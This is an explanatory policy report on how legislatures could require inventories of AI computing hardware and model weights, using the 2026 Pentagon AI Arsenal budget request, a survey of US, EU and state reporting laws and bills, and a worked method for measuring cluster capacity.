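# Reporting AI Compute and Model-Weight Inventories to Legislators

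## What a compute and model-weight inventory is, and why a legislature would ask for one

An AI compute and model-weight inventory is a dated account of the computing hardware that trains and runs artificial intelligence systems and of the model weights, the stored files that make up those systems. Each entry records what the holding is, how much of it exists, where it is and which organisation controls it. A legislature might want such an account so that it knows what already exists before it pays for more, as it would with missiles in depots. In 2026 the United States Congress was considering a purchase of that kind.

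### The AI Arsenal request

In April 2026 the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, asked for $29.5 billion for its AI Arsenal programme in fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. According to its *Defense-Wide Justification Book Volume 1 of 2* (2026), the department would buy hardened data centres at several sites, built to the standard for handling the most sensitive intelligence. At the same time, it would buy the initial fleet of AI supercomputers and graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work) to go inside them. The stated aim is to stop paying for "scattered clusters" of GPUs and build one organised portfolio. A Pentagon official quoted in DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* stressed that the government would own the result.

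The case for buying rests on a claim about hardware the Department already has. In the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), officials call the present clusters "fragmented, disconnected" and fiscally unsustainable, and they promise that a central programme will eliminate redundancy. They may well be right, but readers cannot test the claim because neither document gives a count of the existing clusters. If the clusters stand idle half the time because each belongs to a different office, better sharing could come close to doubling the useful capacity without buying any chips. If they already run day and night on ageing chips, the case for buying is strong, but the problem is not redundancy.

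To tell these situations apart, a member of Congress would need to know the number of chips by model and year of purchase, where they are, the classification of the networks they serve, how heavily the chips are used, and whether the government owns or rents them. The member would also want to know what earlier funding is already paying for. For example, the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the military's global network, has announced a $931 million agreement to modernise its data centres. A baseline would show how far that work overlaps with AI Arsenal.

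The press reported a second figure. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure* described a $4.2 billion request for "Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure", with no funding in earlier years and no agency named in the budget table. This is additional money, and the detailed table in the Overview assigns it to DISA. Both sums belong to a larger request of $46.0 billion:

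| Part of the request | Who would spend it | Kind of spending | Amount | Units listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Arsenal | Office of the Secretary | Procurement | $29.5 billion | None |
| Sovereign AI Infrastructure | DISA | Procurement | $4.2 billion | None |
| Sovereign AI Infrastructure | DISA | Operation and maintenance | $12.3 billion | None |

Readers may also see a figure of $30.5 billion, which combines AI Arsenal with $1 billion for an unrelated national investment fund on the same budget line.

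The last column of the table gives no quantity for AI Arsenal, so nobody can calculate a unit cost. By contrast, the same attachment requests 1,429 PAC-3 MSE air-defence missiles for the Army at $6.1 billion, and a further 1,125 to cover a 2026 shortfall at $4.8 billion. Both batches cost about $4.28 million a missile. Many items in the attachment have no quantity, including building repairs and one missile whose details are classified. A data centre is also awkward to count, but the GPUs inside it can be counted.

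### What became of the money

All $46.0 billion is mandatory money, and the discretionary budget includes nothing for AI Arsenal. In the American budget, discretionary money comes through the yearly appropriations acts and mandatory money through other laws. The administration wanted to get the mandatory part of its defence request, $350 billion in total, through reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority.

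Senior senators of the president's party disliked the reconciliation route. *'A terrible risk'* (Novelly, 2026) reported in June that Senate appropriators held out little hope for another defence reconciliation bill. Mitch McConnell, who chairs their defence subcommittee, called it "not an option", according to *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* (Smith, 2026). By 11 August, three of the four House and Senate committees had marked up the defence request, according to *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* (McDougall, 2026). The Senate appropriators' version, which is a committee bill and not law, would move nearly $69 billion of the mandatory request, about a fifth, into regular spending. Missile defence and F-35 fighters are among the items that would benefit, according to the bill summary, *Defense, 2027*, by Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans.

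As the November 2026 midterm elections approached, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was still pressing for at least $350 billion through reconciliation regardless of the election result, according to a notice carried with Defense Daily's *Pentagon May Make ‘Tradeoffs’ For Low-Cost Autonomous Tech Without Reconciliation Funds*. AI Arsenal had a plan but no appropriation at that point. A shortfall would make an inventory more useful, since the Department would have to rely on the clusters it already has.

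### Chips, weights and checkpoints

An accelerator is a chip that performs many simple multiplications and additions at once. The most common kind is the GPU, which engineers first designed to draw images on screens. It also suits AI because both jobs repeat the same arithmetic over long tables of numbers. A single accelerator would take far too long to train a large model, so operators join thousands of them into a cluster with fast network links. A total count of chips would not show whether ten thousand accelerators are in one building, where they can work on one job, or spread over forty bases, where they can do so only with great difficulty.

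An AI model is, in effect, a very long formula whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training a language model starts from random weights. The computing cluster feeds the model a batch of text, and the model predicts each next fragment of a word. Software measures how wrong the predictions were and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The cluster repeats this for weeks or months. The result is a set of files containing the final weights. To run the model, a computer loads those files onto accelerator chips and computes answers without changing the weights. Running one copy takes far less hardware than training the model did, but a company that serves millions of users may need as many chips as it used for training.

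Operators also save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training so that they don't lose a month's work if the hardware fails. A long training run can produce hundreds of checkpoints, and the late ones are often nearly as capable as the finished model.

An inventory needs separate parts for hardware and weights because weights can be moved and used without the cluster that produced them. A model with 500 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The cluster that trained it fills a building, uses as much power as a town, and could not be moved unnoticed. Anyone who obtains the drive can run the model with ordinary software on a small fraction of that hardware. A count of chips is therefore a good guide to who could train a new model, but a much poorer guide to who could use an existing one.

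### Whose holdings?

People who ask for "an inventory of AI compute" may mean the government's own holdings, private holdings within the country, or a foreign rival's holdings. Different people would have to compile each inventory, and the quality of the numbers would vary widely.

The AI Arsenal debate needs an inventory of the government's own compute and model weights. The Department of War could compile its own, with DISA or the Department's chief information officer polling each office. For the whole executive branch, the natural choice is the budget office that already reviews every agency's spending. But an agency can own equipment without having a list of it. For 2027, the Department is requesting $37.1 million to buy cataloguing data for F-35 spare parts, so that the Air Force and Navy can take over managing a stock that the aircraft's manufacturers now help to track. Computing clusters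 that separate offices bought as the need arose will probably be no easier to trace.

Private holdings are the larger issue. At a Senate hearing in May 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said American laboratories would be spending hundreds of billions of dollars within a couple of years, as quoted in The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. Only the companies know what they hold, and many will regard it as a trade secret, so a full count needs an agency with the legal power to demand answers. In the United States, the Commerce Department is an obvious candidate because it already administers export controls on chips. Sellers' shipping records and electricity supply data could help check the companies' answers.

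No one files a declaration of a rival country's compute and model weights, so intelligence agencies have to estimate them from evidence such as shipments, satellite images and power use, and an honest estimate is a range. Officials often give a different kind of number instead. Michael told the senators that the United States had a lead of six to twelve months over China, and he cited a government evaluation in which the lead had grown. That is a judgement about how good each side's models are, and it is consistent with many different numbers of Chinese chips. Michael also accused Chinese developers of "distilling" American models, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers. Distillation does not transfer a weights file, so it would not change even a perfect American inventory of weights.

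The categories overlap, which can inflate a total. The $46.0 billion request includes money for facilities that contractors own and operate on the Department's behalf. A cluster in one of these facilities could appear in the government's list because the government pays for it, and in the private list because a company runs it. One workable rule is to enter each cluster once, under the organisation that controls it, and note the customer beside it.

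### From custodian to committee

That controlling organisation is the custodian, regardless of who owns the chips or the files, and reporting starts there because the custodian can count them directly. It files a declaration of what it held on a fixed date. The date has to be the same for everyone, or a batch of chips that changes hands between two filings will show up in both. The receiving agency converts the declarations to common units, removes duplicates, checks a sample of entries and calculates totals. It then sends a report to the legislature, with a classified annex for details such as the exact location of sites. The committee can send questions back through the agency to the custodians, and much of the report's value comes from prompting such questions, for example about why a total fell by a third since last year.

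It matters which committee receives the report, because the members who would pay for new AI infrastructure may not be the ones who pay to keep DISA's existing systems running. Federal Budget IQ explains in *DISA's Expanding Budget* that the mandatory request falls to the committees that write defence authorisation law, while the House Appropriations Committee handled DISA's regular budget and funded it in full. A report addressed to only one group would leave the other without the inventory.

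Congress could write a reporting duty into the annual defence authorisation act. In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) found that the Senate's draft for 2027 contains many new reporting requirements and limits officials' travel until they meet set objectives. Travel limits are a small sanction, but they affect the people who can get the report finished.

The most direct use of an inventory is in deciding appropriations. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, writes that commands mostly buy AI software from operation and maintenance accounts, which the war with Iran has drained, and that the White House's $87.6 billion emergency request in June set aside nothing specifically for AI software. Lackey's company sells such software, so Lackey has an interest in the argument. Still, a committee that could see the planned chips next to the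 software budget could fairly ask what the chips would run.

An inventory can also help a legislature write security rules. Strict protection is expensive, and a list of which sites hold the weights of the most capable models lets a legislature require it there without imposing it on every university cluster. For export controls, legislators would want to compare domestic capacity with what has gone abroad; Michael put chips first among the things that sustain the American lead. Emergency planners need a current list, because an out-of-date one can be worse than none. If a large data centre loses power or an attacker gets into it, they have to know which other clusters could take over its essential work and who has the authority to shut a machine down at any hour.

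### Incident reports and use-case lists

Legislatures also receive, or ask for, two documents that are easily mistaken for an inventory. One is an incident report, which describes what went wrong, when the custodian noticed and what it did next. If a thief copied a checkpoint on 3 March, the custodian's inventory for 31 March would be the same as the one for 28 February, because copying leaves the original in place. Members would need the incident report to learn of the theft, and the inventory to learn how many models of similar quality the custodian held and which other sites kept the same file.

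A use-case list records what an organisation does with AI. The Department of War provides something close to one in its explanation of a separate $500 million request for demonstration projects, which lists automation in support of cyber operations, intelligence reporting, manufacturing and maintenance. Those uses might all run on one model in one rented cluster, or each might have its own, and the list would be the same. The list also omits hardware that nobody uses, which is what a committee weighing a claim of redundancy most wants to find. If each cluster and each model had a single identifier, used in all three documents, a reader could trace a use to the machine that runs it and an incident to the files it exposed.

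## Which laws and bills already ask for parts of it

No law in force in the United States or the European Union appears to require anyone to give a legislature a full inventory of compute and model weights. Several laws require parts of one, such as a notice that a company has trained a very large model, a report that someone has stolen its weights, or a data centre's yearly electricity use. Most of this information goes to executive agencies, and legislators see summaries at most. The United States once had a federal measure covering both clusters and weights, but it lasted less than fifteen months.

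### Executive Order 14110 and the bill that followed it

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI, signed in October 2023, gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring two sets of reports. Companies training the largest models had to report their training plans, who owned and possessed the model weights, how they protected those weights, and the results of their safety tests. Organisations with a large enough computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

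The interim threshold for models was 10^26 operations of training (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. A cluster counted if its machines were in one data centre, had network links faster than 100 gigabits a second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second, which takes roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators at a 16-bit number format. Because the test applied to each data centre, a company with ten sites of 90,000 H100s each would not have had to report any of its 900,000 chips under it.

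Even so, the reports would have supplied a good part of an inventory. They would not have shown the chips' models and ages or how heavily their owners used them. A company asked who possessed the weights could also have given just its own name, without the number of copies. The reports went to the Commerce Department, not to Congress.

The administration took its power to demand answers from the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Section 705 lets the government obtain information from companies, by subpoena if necessary. Anyone who wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. Critics objected that Congress had written the Act to secure supplies for defence, not to supervise a new industry indefinitely. But Commerce had long used section 705 to survey defence suppliers, and a survey of AI clusters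 is not obviously different. The courts never settled the matter. Section 705 also expires unless Congress keeps extending it, so a permanent inventory based on it would depend on those extensions.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, proposed a lasting version in September 2024. The rule would have required companies to tell the Bureau every quarter whether they were carrying out a covered training run or acquiring a covered cluster, or planned to do so within six months. They would then have had 30 days to answer questions from the Bureau. A company that dropped below the thresholds would have had to keep confirming for a time that it had nothing to report, which would have let officials distinguish it from a company that had failed to report. The Bureau expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies.

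President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before Commerce had finalized the rule. A president can issue an executive order quickly and without a vote, but the next president can revoke it just as quickly. A legislature that wants figures it can compare over ten years therefore needs to require them by statute.

Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues had proposed such a law a month earlier. Their bill, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), S. 5616, would have created an AI safety office in the Commerce Department. It kept the order's main thresholds but required less information about hardware. The owner of a data centre above 10^20 operations a second would have reported only the site's location and the owner's name, not the peak throughput, which the owner would have had to work out anyway to know whether the rule applied.

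On weights, the bill would have required developers to report how they were following federal security standards, but not which files they held. It covered only models "accessible to users in the United States", so a company could have argued that the law didn't apply to a model it kept for its own staff. The new office's yearly report to Congress would have included statistics on its model reviews, but the bill didn't require hardware totals. Penalties would have been up to $1 million a day. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended, and AGORA, a public database of AI laws, lists it as defunct in its entry on the bill (2024).

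### What the defence acts in force require

Two recent defence authorisation acts contain duties related to an inventory. The closest match to the AI Arsenal question is section 1532 of the fiscal 2025 act, which became law on 23 December 2024. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Title XV, Subtitle D ("Artificial Intelligence")* (2024) describes it as an expansion plan for high-performance computing. Section 1531 of the 2026 act amended this plan. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), the Secretary of Defense must now ensure that planning for data centres on military installations accounts for energy and usage requirements.

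Neither summary mentions a count of existing machines. But officials can hardly plan an expansion without knowing roughly what they already have, so the office that writes the roadmap probably has at least a rough list. A committee could ask for that list without new legislation. It would cover computing hardware but not model weights.

The Federal Information Technology Acquisition Reform Act of 2014 required agencies to send the White House budget office inventories of their data centres, as part of a drive to close surplus ones. It is a useful precedent for requiring inventories, but an inventory of AI compute would need a different unit, since a room of old office servers and a hall full of accelerators each count as one data centre.

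Two sections of the 2026 act cover the security of AI systems. Section 1512 requires a department-wide policy on threats to these systems, including counterfeit parts and unauthorised access. Section 1513 extends security requirements to contractors who develop, deploy, store or host AI for the Department. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, note that officials must weigh the security benefits against slower AI development, and that these officials had to give Congress a status update by 16 June 2026. A contractor that complies will need to know where its weights are, but nothing in the summaries of section 1513 requires it to share that information.

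Section 1533 comes closer to a list of models. It sets up a team to assess the AI models that the Department uses, with a common framework due in June 2027 and assessments of all "major" systems due by 1 January 2028. The team must identify those systems before it can assess them all. A system is major if it has at least 500 users in the Department each year, and systems used only for research or testing do not count. Basumallik and colleagues object that these exclusions may leave out the Department's most advanced and consequential systems. The objection is even stronger for an inventory of weights, because a thief who copies a model from a classified network gets the same file however few people use it.

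The same section requires the Department to brief the defence committees within 30 days of each major milestone, and members could use a briefing to ask for the list of systems, the weights behind each one and the clusters that run them. A separate committee of senior officials under section 1535 must report to Congress by 31 January 2027 on the path of advanced AI, including its infrastructure needs. Section 6602 requires the intelligence agencies' technology chiefs to identify commonly used AI systems that other agencies could adopt. That could become a useful register, but its purpose is to save duplicated effort, so there would be no reason to list a system with only one possible user.

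The House and Senate bills for fiscal 2027, H.R. 8800 and S. 4784, were still under negotiation in July 2026. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the AI provisions in the committee versions dealt with autonomous weapons, procurement and adversaries' capabilities. The tracking site Bill Sponsor lists the Senate bill as including power-supply rules for certain leases of military land and a study of the Department's electronics requirements. Either provision could produce figures that an inventory would need, but neither one's title mentions a count of accelerators.

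Representative Jackson of Texas offered the *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which addresses insider threats at AI contractors. The Secretary of Defense would write voluntary security guidance and send the defence committees one report by 1 July 2028, but contractors would not have to file anything.

### Bills aimed at contractors and developers

Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand have proposed a compulsory version, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. It would cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Within 180 days, the defence secretary would issue rules requiring those companies to report their security practices, who has access to their model weights, and any past incidents. At least once every 90 days, each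 company would certify that its submissions were still accurate and complete.

The 90-day certification is the provision most worth copying. A company can answer a single question about access by asking around, but to certify four times a year that its answer is complete, with legal consequences if it is wrong, it needs to keep a register. A list of people with access still doesn't show how many copies exist, since engineers might share one copy or make several each. As Vincent describes the bill, the companies report to the Pentagon, so a committee would still have to ask the Pentagon for the results.

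The $100 million threshold needs a careful definition. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with four AI companies, each worth up to $200 million. All four qualify if the threshold applies to the contract ceiling, but some may not if it applies to the money the government has committed. A threshold based on contracts also makes coverage depend on which companies sell to the Pentagon. The Pentagon's May 2026 agreements with eight companies for work on classified networks left out Anthropic, a leading developer with which it is in dispute.

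Gillibrand's earlier bill, S. 4656, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), has no minimum contract value. It would apply to any company that supplies the Department with a frontier model, meaning one the Secretary has designated as important to national security. The company would have to report theft of weights or tampering with checkpoints within 72 hours of discovering it, and a serious vulnerability or alarming model behaviour within seven days. The Department would then have seven days to notify the Armed Services committees. Even if everyone met these deadlines, members could wait ten days to hear of a theft and two weeks to hear of a vulnerability. The bill went to the Senate Armed Services Committee in June 2026.

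Representative Moran's U.S. House bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would extend to developers that do not sell to the Pentagon. The Commerce Department would decide which models were dangerous enough to cover, and their developers would have to report serious incidents, including thefts of weights, within seven days. If a report described an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm, Commerce would have to inform congressional leaders named in the bill within 48 hours.

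Anyone drafting an inventory law could borrow Moran's definition of weights. It covers numerical values and other internal parts of a model that are "sufficient to reproduce, substantially reproduce, or enable the operational use of the model". A compressed copy or a late checkpoint would count. It is less clear whether the definition covers a small add-on file that works only with the original weights.

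The bill would also bar federal, state and local governments from using the reports to regulate the developer that filed them or to bring an enforcement action against it, except to enforce the reporting duty itself or respond to a danger. This would probably make companies more candid. But if Congress copied the restriction into an inventory law and members learned from a report that a company kept its most capable model at nine poorly protected sites, an agency would struggle to use that report to justify stricter rules at those sites.

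### Bills that would count China's holdings

The most detailed requests for an inventory concern another country, China. Representatives Moylan, Vindman and Huizenga introduced the *China AI Power Report Act* (H.R. 6275) in the House in November 2025. Senators Husted and Warner have a closely matching Senate bill with the same title. Both bills would require officials to send Congress a first report within 180 days and further reports annually for three years. Under the House bill, the Commerce Secretary would write the report and address it to the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees.

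Under the Senate version, officials would count the chips and servers of China's five most capable organisations by type, add up their computing power, and trace the suppliers. They would report the location, energy capacity and computing capacity of the data centres China uses for advanced AI. For each important model, they would report the number of parameters, the training compute and its number format, and the clusters that trained and ran it. No bill described here would give members as much detail about American clusters. This is partly because the bills call for intelligence estimates, which don't require American companies to reveal anything. Neither version covers where Chinese developers store their weights or how many copies they keep, though officials would examine the files of open-weight models, which anyone can download.

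A draft bill by Representative Moolenaar would also need an American total. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act* (2026), or SCALE Act, would have the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence estimate the AI hardware available to China, Russia and other rivals as a percentage of the hardware in the United States. They would estimate the hardware inside those countries quarter by quarter. Officials would normally refuse any export licence that took the rivals' combined share above 5 per cent.

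The ceiling for rivals therefore depends heavily on the American total. If the United States has the equivalent of 8 million H100s, the ceiling is 400,000. If officials overestimate the American stock at 10 million, the ceiling rises to 500,000, and 100,000 more chips could go abroad with no change in the rule. Yet American owners would have no duty to report their chips, so officials would have to estimate the American total too. The draft also counts hardware that rivals rent remotely outside their own countries, so a cluster in Texas with a Chinese customer could appear in both the rivals' total and the American one.

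### Two reporting duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act is in force and has a lower threshold than the American measures. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in the American order. Since August 2025, providers have had to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting that threshold, or of learning that it will. They must also keep technical documentation, including the number of parameters and the training compute, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request.

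The Commission can use these notices to list the largest models on the European market and their providers. It could not use the list to work out where the weights are. It also could not calculate how much hardware a provider has, because training compute measures the total work done, and a cluster that runs for six months can do as much work as one twice the size that runs for three.

Under the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive and a 2024 regulation that implements it, operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment must file a yearly return to a European database. The return covers the site's owner and location, its energy and water use, and measures of server and storage capacity, but it does not separate accelerators from other machines. Sites that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt. The Commission publishes totals and keeps individual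 returns confidential.

In the first round, only about a third of the data centres the Commission expected to report did so, according to its own 2025 assessment. A member of parliament who assumed the published total covered the whole sector would have been badly wrong, even if every return was accurate. The Commission could measure the shortfall because it had a separate estimate of how many sites existed. The low threshold is part of the difficulty, since 500 kilowatts can power only a few hundred H100s and many small operators have to file. Two American bills from 2026, H.R. 9183 and S. 4727, apply to facilities above 50 megawatts, enough for perhaps 35,000 H100s. Far fewer sites would have to report, and a grid operator is likely to know about all of them.

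### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the Office summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments for models they use internally, normally every three months. From 2027, the Office will report incidents to the state legislature every year, with the details combined and the names removed.

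Theft of weights counts as a critical incident only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and kept it for later use, the developer would not have to report the theft as a critical incident.

A less noticed provision of the same act sets up a consortium to design a public computing cluster, CalCompute, and to send the legislature an analysis of the public, private and non-profit cloud computing already in the state. The analysis would give legislators the kind of baseline that Congress lacks for AI Arsenal. But the consortium's work depends on funding from the legislature, and the law does not require companies to give the consortium their figures.

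New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's definitions. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and the largest will have to register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The register will identify companies the state can ask about compute and weights, but it will not list what they hold.

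### The instruments side by side

| Instrument | Who reports to whom | What | Threshold | How often | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Developers and cluster owners to Commerce | Possession of weights; location and power of clusters | 10^26 operations; 10^20 a second | Ongoing | Revoked January 2025 |
| Commerce proposal | The same | Covered training runs and clusters, with follow-up questions | As above, with faster network links | Quarterly | Not final when the order ended |
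| S. 5616 | Data-centre owners and developers to Commerce | Site and owner; security of weights | As in the order | For Commerce to decide | Defunct |
| Section 1532 (2025), amended by 1531 (2026) | Department of Defense | Roadmap for more computing | None in the summaries | Roadmap | In force |
| Sections 1512 and 1513 (2026) | Department of Defense to defence committees | Security policy; progress on contractor security | None in the summaries | Update due June 2026 | In force |
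| Section 1533 (2026) | Department of Defense to defence committees | Assessment of major AI systems | 500 users a year | After each milestone | In force |
| Jackson amendment | Department of Defense to defence committees | Insider threats; voluntary guidance | AI contractors | Once, by July 2028 | Offered June 2026 |
| Banks–Gillibrand bill | Contractors to the Pentagon | Access to weights; security; incidents | $100 million in contracts | Certified every 90 days | Proposed by October 2026 |
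| S. 4656 | Contractors to the Pentagon, then Armed Services committees | Incidents | Designated frontier models | 72 hours or 7 days | In committee, June 2026 |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Developers to Commerce, then congressional leaders | Incidents | For Commerce to decide | 7 days | Bill text, June 2026 |
| China AI Power Report Act | Commerce to two committees (House version) | China's chips, clusters and models | Models most relevant to security | Yearly, with an end date | House bill introduced November 2025 |
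| SCALE Act | Commerce and intelligence director to four committees | Rivals' hardware as a share of America's | Export-controlled hardware | After each update of the metrics | Discussion draft, April 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Model providers to the Commission | Notice of a large model | 10^25 operations | Once per model | In force |
| EU data-centre scheme | Operators to an EU database | Energy, water, capacity | 500 kilowatts | Yearly | In force |
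| California's frontier act | Developers to Emergency Services | Incidents; risk summaries | 10^26 operations; $500 million revenue for summaries | 15 days; every three months | In force |
| New York's frontier act | Developers to state authorities | Incidents; registration | Close to California's | 72 hours for incidents | Takes effect January 2027 |

### The power to compel an answer

Congress can already compel reports on the government's own clusters and weights by withholding money until they arrive. It can reach contractors almost as easily through their contracts. S. 4656 would require the Department to put the reporting clause into new contracts 30 days after enactment and add it to existing ones within 90 days. No agency would need a new enforcement office, although a company could avoid the clause by giving up the work.

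For everyone else, the government needs either a new statute or another broad reading of the Defense Production Act. Penalties in the bills are far higher than that Act's $10,000 fine. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, a company could owe up to $2 million for each day of a continuing violation, or $730 million over a year, which is significant even for a very large developer. The bill would also let Commerce subpoena witnesses and inspect records. An inventory law would need similar powers, because without them an agency could fine a company for filing late but could not check whether the filing was accurate.

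### Fields that none of them covers

Someone drafting an inventory requirement could take the cluster fields from the 2023 order, the certification from Banks and Gillibrand, and the definition of weights from Moran. Several other fields would still have no template in American domestic law.

| Field | Nearest existing wording | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators by model and year of purchase | Bills on China count chips by type | Any such count for American clusters |
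| Utilisation | Planning for new military data centres considers usage | How busy existing chips are |
| Copies of weights and where they are | The 2023 order's "ownership and possession" | Number of copies, location and custodian of each |
| Checkpoints | S. 4656 covers tampering | A list of those that custodians keep |
| Disposals | None | Chips scrapped or sold; weights deleted |
| Link between models and clusters | Bills on China connect models to clusters | The same connection for American models |

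Utilisation matters most for testing the claim of redundancy behind AI Arsenal. The number and location of copies matter most for security, but existing laws and bills give a drafter the least precedent for requiring them. The bills on theft assume that a company knows which copies it should have. If a former employee took a drive containing an old, unlisted checkpoint, the company might never discover the loss, in which case the 72-hour deadline would never start.

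## Measuring computing capacity

Suppose a cloud company runs 100,000 Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, on one campus in Ohio. The cluster is imaginary but its numbers are realistic. Its entry in an inventory could look like this:

| Field | Entry for the Ohio cluster | Decision that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip model and count | 100,000 H100s, bought in 2024 | When to replace chips; which export rules apply |
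| Peak throughput | 9.9 × 10^19 dense 16-bit operations a second | Whether the cluster crosses a legal threshold |
| Memory | 80 gigabytes a chip, read at 3.35 terabytes a second | Which chips to buy for running large models |
| Network speed | 400 gigabits a second per chip, with all chips on one network | Whether to treat the site as able to train a frontier model |
| Power capacity | 145 megawatts, excluding cooling | Grid connections and backup supply |
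| Site | One campus; address in the classified annex | Physical protection and emergency plans |
| Owner | A leasing company that investors set up | Whose consent a sale or export needs |
| Operator | The cloud company | Whom to inspect, or order to shut down |
| Main tenants | An AI developer, 60,000 chips; the Department of War, 25,000 | Who needs other capacity if the site fails |
| Status | 100,000 running; 20,000 more on order | How much new capacity to fund this year |
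| Utilisation | 35% of peak over the last 90 days | Whether sharing could replace buying |

The custodian should give the exact chip model, because chips from the same family can differ in important ways. Epoch AI, a research group that publishes most of the public estimates of the world's AI hardware, notes that Nvidia's financial reports combine sales of the H100 with those of its successor, the H200. Both chips have the same peak throughput, but the H200 has more memory, at 141 gigabytes. Just holding a model with 500 billion weights at two bytes each takes at least thirteen H100s or eight H200s. The H200 also reads its memory about 40% faster. This helps because a chip running a language model has to keep fetching the weights from memory as it generates text, and often spends longer waiting for them than calculating.

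Network speed matters more for training. The chips in a training run repeatedly combine their corrections to the weights, and all of them wait for the slowest link. If the Ohio campus had a fast network only within each hall of 10,000 chips, it would work more like ten medium-sized clusters than one very large one. The entry therefore needs to include both the network speed and the size of the largest group of chips on one fast network.

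### From chips to operations per second

Peak capacity is a sum over the chip models in a cluster:

*Peak capacity = (number of chips of model A × throughput of one A) + (number of chips of model B × throughput of one B) + …*

Throughput depends on the number format, which sets how many binary digits, or bits, represent each number. Most recent chips can do about twice as many operations a second in an 8-bit format as in a 16-bit format, but with less precision. An H100 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 1,979 trillion at 8 bits. The Ohio cluster therefore has a peak of 9.9 × 10^19 operations a second at 16 bits and about 2 × 10^20 at 8 bits.

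Nvidia also advertises figures twice as high, which a chip can reach only when half the numbers in its calculation are zeros in a fixed pattern. Engineers call this sparsity, and "dense" throughput is the figure without it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre estimates halves the advertised figure because, as far as Epoch AI knows, most frontier training runs use 8-bit numbers without sparsity. A custodian who copied the advertised 8-bit figure would report the Ohio cluster at 4 × 10^20, four times its dense 16-bit figure.

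The way operations are counted has legal consequences. S. 5616, the lapsed U.S. Senate bill, set the threshold for a data centre at 10^20 "integer or floating-point operations per second" without naming a number format. About 101,000 H100s reach that figure at dense 16-bit throughput, 50,500 at dense 8-bit, and 25,300 at 8-bit with sparsity. A company with 60,000 H100s could therefore have argued that it was well below the threshold while officials argued that it was well above.

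A drafter can fix this by writing "dense 8-bit operations" into the law. The law could instead multiply throughput by the number of bits, as the total processing performance measure in American export controls does. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations or 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and multiplying each figure by its number of bits gives almost the same result, so a company gains nothing by choosing one format over the other. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of accelerators sold since 2022, notes that the choice of format seldom changes a comparison between chips, because halving the bits usually doubles the speed. The choice does change a comparison between a cluster and a fixed threshold.

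It would be safest for custodians to file only chip models and counts. The receiving agency could then apply one published table of specifications to every filing, and would have to correct any error in the table only once.

The agency could use the same table to convert a mixed fleet into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI uses dense 8-bit throughput:

*H100-equivalents = peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ (1.979 × 10^15)*

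Google's TPUv7, an accelerator Google designs for itself, performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI uses the 16-bit figure for older chips that cannot work in an 8-bit format. The European Union already plans in H100-equivalents. According to interface, a European think tank, each of the EU's "AI factories" will have up to 25,000 H100-equivalents, and each proposed "gigafactory" at least 100,000.

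### Work done and utilisation

Peak capacity is a rate. To find out how much computing a cluster did over a period, an official also needs its utilisation and the length of the period:

*Work done = peak capacity × utilisation × seconds*

At 35% utilisation, the Ohio cluster did about 2.7 × 10^26 operations in ninety days (9.89 × 10^19 operations per second × 0.35 × 7.776 × 10^6 seconds). That is nearly three times the 10^26 at which the 2023 executive order required developers to report a model. At the same rate, the cluster could reach 10^26 in 33 days. It could therefore have trained a reportable model even though its capacity was just under the order's threshold for hardware.

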